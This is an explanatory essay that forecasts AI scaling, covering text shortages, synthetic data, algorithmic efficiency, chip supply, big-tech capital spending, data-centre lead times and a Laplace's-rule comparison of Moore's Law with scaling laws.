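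The date when text runs out depends heavily on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters and take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. That is 29 times Our World in Data's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the highest figure for any notable model. With 100 times as much text per parameter, the upper end of what Patel and Han reported, a model would use up the same text with only 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

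The 2022 formula also gives a rough estimate of how much running out of text would matter. If the amount of text stopped growing, enlarging the model could remove the penalty for model size but not the penalty for limited text. With the corrected constants, the penalty for limited text was 0.075 for Chinchilla and would be about 0.011 at 300 trillion tokens. The shortage would stop loss from falling further, but most of the avoidable loss would already be gone. This calculation extrapolates to about 200 times as much text as Chinchilla used, so it could easily be wrong. It also treats all text as equally useful, but text about specialised work is rare and may run out much sooner.

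Developers have responded with *synthetic data*, which is training material that AI models write. It works best where software can check the result. A proof checker can confirm that a new proof is correct, and tests can show whether a program works, so a model can learn from correct work that no person wrote. Without such a check, a model may learn the mistakes of the model that wrote its training text.

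Writing and checking synthetic data takes compute, so using it partly replaces a shortage of text with a need for more chips. Synthetic data seems to have been enough so far, perhaps with help from better selection of human text. The losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fell faster in 2026 than in earlier years, whereas a serious shortage would have slowed the decline. Neither company's curve separates synthetic from human text, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

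The data limit is the only objection that applies directly to the weak form, because the standard formulas no longer hold when fresh text runs out. It also revives Gwern's worry from before GPT-3 that reaching a low enough loss might take more text than exists. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* points out that, with unlimited text, even a giant lookup table would eventually predict as well as anything could. Supporters therefore have to show that neural networks can reach human level with a practical amount of data, not just that the networks' predictions keep improving.

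### How much algorithms contribute

Some critics, including the computer scientist Sara Hooker in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argue that size gets too much credit for recent progress. The evidence for this view became much stronger in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

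By 2026, 10²⁶ FLOP was a small amount of compute for a leading company. It is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do that much in about two days at 40% utilization.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread about the disclosure, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, another commenter there, points out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. Kaplan goes further than McCandlish and thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, 机器之心 reports.

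A study of *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, gives another estimate of how much progress comes from outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from two things, the loss of the pretrained model underneath it and its release date:

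capability score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The constant *c* is the yearly rise in scores among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points, which is 52% (95% interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, so the worry about OpenAI's code-based test may matter less than the comparison of C4 and RedPajama suggests.

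Some of the 52% came from using more compute for reinforcement learning and answering. The rest of the progress accompanied lower loss, which developers achieve through better data and designs as well as larger runs. The 52% is therefore not the share of progress due to algorithms. Companies with closed models may also divide their efforts differently. Still, the study shows that a forecast based only on pretraining loss would have missed about half of the recent improvement in open models.

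Estimates over longer periods vary widely. The best-known, from Epoch AI researchers in 2024, is that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Physical compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over roughly the same period, so even on this high estimate, algorithms account for less than half of the growth in effective compute.

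Estimates like this compare models that different developers trained in different years, which can introduce selection bias. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms, some of the gains from algorithms will look like gains from compute, and the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low. The estimate will be too high if developers with less compute have the better algorithms, perhaps because they need to be more efficient. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite work by Whitfill suggesting that a correction could cut the 22,000-fold figure by about a factor of ten. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also found that published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

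Gundlach and colleagues avoided this bias by running experiments. They trained small models, removed modern improvements and measured how much extra compute the older versions needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions, because some of them overlap. Even when the team included improvements that other researchers had measured, the total reduction at small scale was less than 100-fold.

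Most of the missing progress seems to come from algorithms that help more as compute grows. The main example is the switch from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which can process a whole passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

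The reason is that the two designs improve at different rates. If the avoidable loss of the old design falls as *C*^(−*a*) and that of the new one falls as *C*^(−*b*), with *b* larger than *a*, the saving in compute is

saving ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *a* were 0.04 and *b* were 0.05, for example, every hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the saving by 2.5. Hestness and colleagues had found that new designs barely change the exponent. The transformer seems to be the exception, but the improvements made to it after 2017 barely changed the exponent either.

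Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute developers used in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. The exact figures are uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. The experiments also provided little evidence about the effect of better training data, which Patel and Han found had cut compute needs 12-fold even for small models.

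Algorithmic progress may therefore depend on growth in compute more than critics of scaling assume. Developers have little reason to adopt a design that saves little compute on small training runs until they can afford large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In his invented example, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. Researchers also need compute to find such improvements, because they have to test many ideas that fail.

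Davidson thinks this dependence has only a small effect on the rates that AI companies measure themselves, since they probably compare algorithms every few months. It matters more for a ten-year forecast. A forecaster who multiplies growth in physical compute by a fixed rate of algorithmic progress assumes that algorithms would keep improving at that rate even if compute stopped growing. If many of the algorithmic gains depend on scale, a slowdown in spending on compute would slow both.

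The role of algorithms is the strongest evidence against the narrow version of the strong form, in which developers only have to enlarge the networks they already have. It is weaker evidence against Sutton's broader claim that the most successful methods are those that make good use of more computation. The transformer is one such method, but researchers had to invent it, and no scaling curve fitted to LSTMs would have predicted when they would.

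## How much of the growth is better chips, and how long spending can rise

Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute. The rest comes from developers spending more on each training run. If that spending stopped rising, each tenfold increase in compute would take about four times as long as it does now. Spending will probably keep rising through 2027, because the largest technology companies have already committed much of the money. After that, further growth in spending depends on AI revenue, investors, and how quickly companies can build data centres, power plants and chip factories.

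### Dividing the growth between chips and money

Training compute equals spending multiplied by the FLOP that each dollar buys, so the two growth rates multiply as well. In November 2026, Epoch AI put growth in the cost of training leading models at 3.5-fold a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold. Together they give

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

which is close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and shows how much each part contributes:

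ln 3.5 + ln 1.49 = 1.25 + 0.40 = 1.65

Chips supply 0.40 of the 1.65, or 24%, and spending supplies the other 76%.

The close match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 while the price-performance trend covers only 2023 to 2025. Given Epoch AI's margin of error for price-performance, better chips could account for anywhere from 19 to 31% of fivefold growth.

Different data give a similar answer. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) compared the roughly 24,000 A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Total computing speed grows about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. With price-performance improving about 1.4-fold a year, better chips account for 27% of that growth.

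On a fixed budget, with only better chips to help, a tenfold gain would take 5.8 years instead of 1.4.

The longer wait applies to a single training run. The world's stock of chips would grow faster for a while, because each year's purchases add to the chips already in use. Suppose companies' annual purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year, then slowed to 1.49-fold when budgets froze. If nobody retired old chips, the stock would still grow by 89% in the first year, 70% in the second and 61% in the third. It would reach ten times its starting size after about four and a half years.

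### How training compute outgrew the supply of chips

Training compute has grown much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a dip in sales while Nvidia was between two generations of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates such figures from company revenue, prices and press reports, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 either way.

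Better chips account for 44% (ln 1.49 / ln 2.5) of the growth in computing power sold, compared with a quarter of the faster growth in training compute.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and supply grows 2.5-fold, the remaining factor of two each year has to come from elsewhere. Longer training runs provide a factor of about 1.4. Most of the other factor of 1.4 has to come from the largest developers taking a growing share of the world's chips. Neither trend can continue for long.

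Runs can't keep getting longer because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose the two together improve at a continuous rate of *r* a year, and a run has to finish by a fixed date. A run that lasts *L* years must start *L* years before that date, with technology that is worse by a factor of *e*^(*rL*). The useful compute is therefore

useful compute ∝ *L* × *e*^(−*rL*)

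which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. That makes *r* equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length 8.6 months. On the current trend, leading runs reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster algorithmic progress would bring the limit closer. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months.

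Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold growth falls to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to make up for it.

The largest developers also have limited room to increase their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If two companies with a 20% share grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold a year, their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80% in five.

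Anthropic and OpenAI may reach the limit of the world's computing capacity sooner. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, Anthropic's budget would buy about 6 times as much computing power each year as the year before, and OpenAI's about 4.5 times as much. If the two companies' combined capacity grew fivefold a year and the world's total grew threefold, a 20% share at the end of 2025 would reach 100% by early 2029. Their growth would have to slow before then, since other companies need chips too.

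A developer can also assign more of its own chips to training and fewer to serving customers. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if developers' total capacity grew more slowly.

Training compute for the largest runs may already be growing more slowly. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is 9.4 × 10²⁶, so the record less than doubled in roughly a year. Both estimates are rough, but a forecaster who assumes training compute is still growing fivefold a year is relying mainly on data from before 2025.

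### The case for growth until 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined four physical limits: electric power, chip production, training data and latency (the unavoidable delay as data pass through a large model). It found that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production the tightest limits. At fivefold annual growth, runs would reach that size 3.3 years after GPT-6 Astra, so the trend could continue until about the start of 2030. The 2025 sequel, *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?*, also forecast that scaling would last until then, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

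Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. When it varied the uncertain capacities and dates, the annual growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. In September 2024 the largest data centre was Elon Musk's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. By November 2026 it was Colossus 2, in the same city, with the equivalent of 1.5 million.

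If the largest site grew 3.3-fold and training runs became 1.4 times as long, training compute would grow 4.6-fold, which is not far from the measured trend. The comparison is rough because companies often divide a large site among several jobs and can also link several sites for one run.

Electricity is the hardest of these inputs to expand quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the demand of New York state. OpenAI's own capacity rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Its computing power grew 17-fold over the same period, so computing per watt grew about 1.34-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at that rate while the world's AI computing grew 2.5-fold a year, power use would grow about 1.9-fold a year, or twelvefold in four years, reaching hundreds of gigawatts by 2030. Utilities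 and governments would have to approve and build new supply at a pace few have ever attempted.

### What the largest companies are spending

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their capital spending, or capex, is therefore a good guide to how much computing the world will have a year or two later. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the results of four of them, leaving out Oracle. Together they spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole of 2026 also rose during the year:

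| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. In this case, construction delays limited spending more than a lack of money did.

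None of the quoted guidance for 2027 includes a figure. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Google expects a significant increase, which its finance chief had already predicted in April, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, about 37% more than in 2026. If each dollar also bought 49% more computing speed, and chips took the same share of the budget, their purchases of computing power would roughly double. That would be a little slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth.

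This spending is getting harder to pay for. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capex would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. At the end of October, Ehsan (2026) reported in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies had reached that point. Fitzgerald found that the four companies he tracked had $62 billion left after capex over the latest twelve months, compared with $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they brought in.

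A company in that position can borrow, sell shares or find partners. Meta, for example, will provide 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas and then lease them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could fund its plans. Google has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so it can't easily cut back in 2027 even if AI revenue disappoints. These commitments make spending fairly predictable for the next year or two, but spending at the end of the decade remains very uncertain.

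Revenue has grown fast enough to keep investors interested. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But spending is starting to look large even beside the world economy. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of annual world output. If the four companies' capex kept growing 70% a year, close to its recent rate, it would pass $6 trillion in 2030, or nearly 6% of today's world output.

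Faster growth would become implausible sooner. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require total capex to grow 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would exceed $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy.

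### Longer lead times

Edelman and Ho argue that investment will slow well before money runs out. Investors don't know what the next model will earn, so they prefer to pay for one step, see the returns and then decide on the next. As projects grow, each step takes longer:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
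| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold rise in compute. In 2025, OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, some developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they estimate that longer lead times would delay it until about 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the longer lead time would add only about two years if it were counted once. The rest of the delay comes from their assumption that investors pause at each step and the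 waits accumulate. They say the increase in lead times could be half as large as they estimate.

They gave Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as an example of a long project, expecting it in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after it began. The current schedule is shorter. Epoch AI's timeline for the site goes from no computing capacity in December 2024 to a projected 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, three years later. But Meta's lease in Louisiana doesn't begin until 2029, so parts of the site may come later, and large projects often slip.

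The two Colossus sites fit the estimate better. Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100s, was built in 122 days. Colossus 2 had no capacity at the end of February 2025, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026, 16 months later. That is eleven times as much computing for about an extra year of building, as Edelman and Ho would predict. Two sites are very little evidence, though, and 122 days was exceptionally fast.

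Longer projects slow growth only if companies wait for one to finish before starting the next, and so far they haven't. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, which would be a long gap by recent standards. Then several much larger sites should open within months of each other, because their owners began building long before Colossus 2 was finished. At 3.7 million H100-equivalents, Hyperion would be about 30% below the record trend for January 2028, or less than four months behind it.

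Spending hasn't slowed either. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year when Edelman and Ho wrote, and the estimate had risen to threefold by November 2026. Their lead times look roughly right, but the effect on investment has been weaker than they expected. A stronger effect could still appear if companies need new chip factories, which take longer to build than data centres and cost far more.

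### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Nesov estimates that the Abilene site costs $22–28 billion and that the price of a leading training system has been rising 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He doesn't expect anyone to pay that much unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

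If the $140 billion system is built and budgets then stay flat, growth falls from 3.55-fold a year to the 1.4-fold that better chips provide. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028. The next 2,000-fold gain would take

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 years

which is until about 2050. Text would also run short. Nesov estimates that the 2028 system could train a model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a mixture-of-experts design would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens. That is almost five times Epoch AI's estimate of all usable public text.

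He expected Abilene to provide the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, close to the 1.0 million by November in Epoch AI's schedule. His 2028 system now looks too ambitious, because it would need about 15 million H100-equivalents, four times as many as Hyperion is due to have at the start of that year. Unless developers join several sites together, growth in the largest training systems may slow earlier than he predicted.

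The date of 2050 is much less certain, because it comes from extending one small growth rate for more than two decades. If chips improved 1.49-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the wait for the next 2,000-fold gain would shorten to 19 years. It would be under 18 years if chips improved 1.4-fold a year and budgets also grew 10% a year after 2028.

Someone replying to Nesov split the growth by what factories produce instead of what buyers spend:

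training compute = speed per area of chip × area produced × share used in the run × training time

In the near term, this commenter expected speed per area to grow 1.35-fold a year, production 1.65-fold and the share of production used in one run 1.5-fold. Together these give 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's figure. AI was then using only 5–10% of TSMC's most advanced production, so it could expand by taking over capacity from other products. Once it has taken that capacity, production for AI can grow only as fast as new factories open, and the share used in one run can't rise forever. The commenter guessed that in the long run production would grow 1.3-fold a year and speed 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold gain would take 17 years.

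The commenter also expected chip makers' profit margins to shrink once demand stopped growing so fast, which would make computing cheaper. Nesov replied that removing every avoidable margin would cut the cost of a training system by at most 60%. That saving equals less than three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year, and it can happen only once.

AI progress may not slow until some time after compute growth does. Another commenter guessed that if companies stopped adding computing power and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its former rate, because researchers would still be learning how to use the machines they had. A slowdown in compute by 2029 might therefore not become obvious in AI models until 2031 or 2032.

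Nesov has since described the same pattern in model size. By his rough estimates, developers could build models with 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and will reach 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. The time for each tenfold increase doubles, from one year to two and then to four. On this view, the fastest year of growth in model size has already passed.

### From shortage to surplus in 2026

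For most of 2026, developers wanted more computing than they could get. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year, and suspected that this was mainly due to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic even agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from a competitor. A companion analysis, listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Customers were evidently willing to pay for more computing than the industry could supply, which is a good reason to keep building capacity.

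By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* was describing a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had committed to rent.

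A few weeks of falling prices don't show that demand has peaked. Many new chips arrived at about the same time, and Parekh says that tighter restrictions on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips abroad may free some for American developers. But lower rents make new data centres harder to justify. Ignoring running costs, a server that would have paid for itself in three years at SpaceX's old rent would take more than four at the new one. Developers who rent those servers get about 40% more computing for the same budget. Falling rents can speed up research in the short term while discouraging the construction that growth after 2028 depends on.

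### Slowing down by choice

Developers or governments could also decide to slow down while money, power and chips were all still available. Fitzgerald expects trillion-dollar capex unless there is some serious "pacing" of AI. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed perplexity-based safety standards that would make a developer wait whenever meeting a standard took longer than training the next model.

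Such an agreement would limit some uses of compute more than others. A developer barred from going below a given perplexity could still spend heavily on reinforcement learning or on running existing models for customers, so chip orders might keep growing while pretraining paused. A direct cap on training compute, if set near the size of the largest runs, would not have stopped most of the Claude models released in 2026, which took far less compute to train.

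Past trends are little help in estimating how likely a deliberate slowdown is, because developers have never agreed to one on this scale. Competition makes an agreement difficult, since any company that stops risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A forecaster can either give a date assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI down, as Lifland and colleagues do, or estimate the chance of an agreement separately and allow for later dates.

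## Which claim is better supported: Moore's Law or the scaling hypothesis

Moore's Law has the longer record, but the weak form of the scaling hypothesis is more likely to hold for the next ten years. Transistor counts stayed close to their trend for decades, but density now grows much more slowly than that trend, for reasons engineers understand. Pretraining loss has followed fitted curves for only about six years, though over a similar range of scale, and no published result shows that extra compute has stopped helping. The strong form has no comparable record because it makes a single prediction, that scale is enough to reach human-level AI, and nobody yet knows whether it is true.

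| | Moore's Law | Scaling hypothesis, weak form | Scaling hypothesis, strong form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of record | 61 years, with density below trend recently | 6 years since the 2020 formulas | None |
| Range covered | About 9 orders of magnitude in transistors per die | About 9 orders of magnitude in compute | Unknown, because nobody knows how much compute the goal needs |
| Successful advance predictions | The 1965 forecast for 1975, and the slower rate forecast in 1975 | The final loss of GPT-4 | None specific enough to fail |
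| Known mechanism | Finer features, larger chips and better layouts | No generally accepted theory | An argument that very good prediction requires understanding |
| Cost of each further step | Each doubling of density takes about 15% more research than the last | Each halving of avoidable loss takes about 49 times the compute | Unknown |
| How failure would show | Published counts and densities fall below trend | A large training run misses its predicted loss | Loss keeps falling but abilities stop improving |

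The table's ranges come from different kinds of figures. Moore estimated in 1965 that the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit. Each die of Nvidia's B100 holds 104 billion transistors, 9.3 orders of magnitude more. The 2020 scaling study covered about seven orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 stayed near the study's trend for roughly two more.

### How good the two records are

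Both claims are supported by a bold advance prediction. Moore forecast a roughly thousandfold increase in components, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But Moore published his forecast ten years before anyone could check it, while OpenAI published its prediction only after it had the result.

Moore's Law's 61-year record is also less consistent than it looks, because the law's meaning has changed. Mollick argues that it is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. The 1965 version was about the cheapest way to make a component. By the early 1980s people used the law to describe memory chips, and later they applied it to processor speed as well.

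Moore also chose his data points. His 1975 graph has none between 1965 and 1968, and he explained in 1979 that almost no products from those years had come close to the complexity that factories could achieve. Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without mentioning this selection, so readers saw an unbroken trend. Mollick later measured one fixed quantity, the density of 43 memory chips sold from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and found that it doubled about every 26 months. The growth was real, but its pace and the way it was defined had changed over time.

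Researchers have revised scaling laws too, first adding a floor to the loss and then correcting the constants. But the broad finding that loss falls smoothly with compute has held since 2020.

Moore's Law has a clear advantage because engineers know why it worked. In 1975 Moore could forecast a slowdown because he had listed the sources of growth and saw that one was nearly used up. Nobody has a similar list for pretraining loss, so researchers might get little warning if the curve bent. Outsiders would also have trouble proving that it had, because the leading developers don't disclose both the loss and the training compute of each model.

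Halving avoidable loss takes 2.4 years at the recent growth rate of compute, but would take almost ten if compute grew only through better chips. This matters for forecasts because progress could slow sharply even if the scaling law held perfectly.

A good record of improvement isn't enough to establish the strong form of the scaling hypothesis. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* compares relying on such a record to planning a trip to the moon by ladder. A ladder's height grows in proportion to the material in it, but no ladder will reach the moon. The essay's examples from AI are more telling. A method called alpha-beta search, combined with good rules of thumb, beats any human at chess but never came close at Go. Decision trees, a simple kind of classifier, can label 45% of the pictures in a standard test correctly, but nobody can get them to 99%. The ladder comparison is less persuasive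 than it was in GPT-3's day, because neural networks have already passed many points where critics expected them to stop. Even so, it shows why success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next.

### An estimate from Laplace's rule

A forecaster who knew nothing about chips or neural networks could still use the length of each record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how. Suppose something has succeeded in all *n* of its trials so far, each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and every value of *p* seemed equally likely at the start. The chance that the next *k* trials all succeed is then

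(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1)

The formula is the average of *p*^*k* over all values of *p*, each weighted by its plausibility after *n* successes. That weight is (*n* + 1)*p*^*n*, so the average is the integral of (*n* + 1)*p*^(*n*+*k*) from 0 to 1.

If each year on trend counts as one success, Moore's Law has 61 successes, and the chance of ten more is 62/72, or 86%. Scaling laws have six, so their chance is 7/17, or 41%. Counting from the 2017 experiments instead of the 2020 ones would raise that to 50%.

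But a scaling law relates loss to compute, so years are an odd way to count its successes. A year in which nobody trained a larger model would test nothing. The next table also counts in orders of magnitude, using transistors for Moore's Law and compute for scaling laws:

| Trend and unit | Record so far (*n*) | Next ten years (*k*) | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's Law, years | 61 | 10 | 86% |
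| Moore's Law, orders of magnitude | 9.3 | 1.5 | 87% |
| Scaling law, years | 6 | 10 | 41% |
| Scaling law, orders of magnitude, compute grows fivefold a year | 9 | 7.0 | 59% |
| Scaling law, orders of magnitude, fivefold for three years and then 1.49-fold | 9 | 3.3 | 75% |
| Scaling law, orders of magnitude, 1.49-fold throughout | 9 | 1.7 | 85% |

The change of unit barely affects Moore's Law, because transistor counts grew at a fairly steady rate. For scaling laws, it raises the estimate from 41% to between 59% and 85%. The estimate is highest if compute grows most slowly, because developers would then be extending the curve less far. Slower growth in compute would also make rapid progress less likely.

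Counting only orders of magnitude beyond the range used to fit the 2020 curves lowers the estimate again. Seven of the nine fall within that range, and a curve usually fits the data used to make it. OpenAI's test with GPT-4 went about four orders of magnitude beyond the fitted range. With *n* = 4, the chance is 42% if compute grows fivefold a year and 74% if it grows 1.49-fold. The same history therefore gives estimates from 41 to 85%, depending on what counts as a trial.

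The rule doesn't help us assess the strong form. With no trials so far, it gives a 50% chance of success on the first one, but that figure comes entirely from the assumption that every value of *p* was equally likely.

### Why the rule's assumptions fail

Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success never changes. It gives a 90-year-old, who has survived 90 years out of 90, a 90% chance of living to 100, which is far too high because the risk of death rises with age. Applying the rule to Moore's Law has a similar problem, because each time manufacturers shrink a transistor, they come closer to the smallest one that works. The industry's roadmap projected only a modest reduction in the spacing between transistor gates by 2037, but a forecaster using the rule would give the same 86% whether or not they knew this.

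The 86% also depends on a perfect record, which Moore's Law no longer has. If one of the 61 years counts as a failure, the chance that the next ten all succeed falls to (61 × 62) / (71 × 72), or 74%. If five years count as failures, it falls to 39%, slightly below the figure for scaling laws counted in years. Even 39% is too high if the five failures are the most recent years, because the rule ignores the order of successes and failures.

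The estimate would hold if success meant only that computation keeps getting cheaper at some rate. Price-performance has risen for about eighty years, which gives a chance of 81/91, or 89%. But when a given amount of compute becomes affordable depends on how fast the price falls.

The years are not independent trials either, because one set of factories and one generation of equipment affect several years at once. As a result, 61 good years provide less evidence than 61 independent trials would. The rule also leaves out the limit that the supply of human text places on scaling laws. The assumption that every value of *p* was equally likely is arbitrary, which is one reason Davidson's work on "semi-informative priors" uses other starting assumptions to forecast AI.

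Nobody can calculate these corrections precisely, but they probably lower the chance that transistor counts double every two years for another decade to well below 86%. They probably raise the chance that loss keeps falling predictably above 41%, because the curves have held over a wide range and developers have found ways to stretch their supply of text.

### When a trend becomes a target

Laplace's rule also assumes that people observe a trend without influencing it, but chip makers planned around Moore's Law. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, Moore himself came to think that the law was close to setting the industry's pace.

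Mollick gives competition from Japan much of the credit for keeping chip companies on Moore's schedule, which belief in the forecast could not do alone. Between 1976 and 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint programme to catch up in chip manufacturing. For the 64K memory chip, most American companies tried experimental techniques that would also prepare them for the following generation, and ran into delays. In earlier years, such delays would have held up the whole generation because too few other companies could make the chips. This time, Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years ahead of most American rivals. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for this kind of memory.

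After that, a company that fell behind this pace lost its customers, and one that tried to move faster risked releasing its chips late. Industry roadmaps later reinforced the pace by setting out what each generation of chips would require, so that makers of equipment and materials could have their parts ready at the same time.

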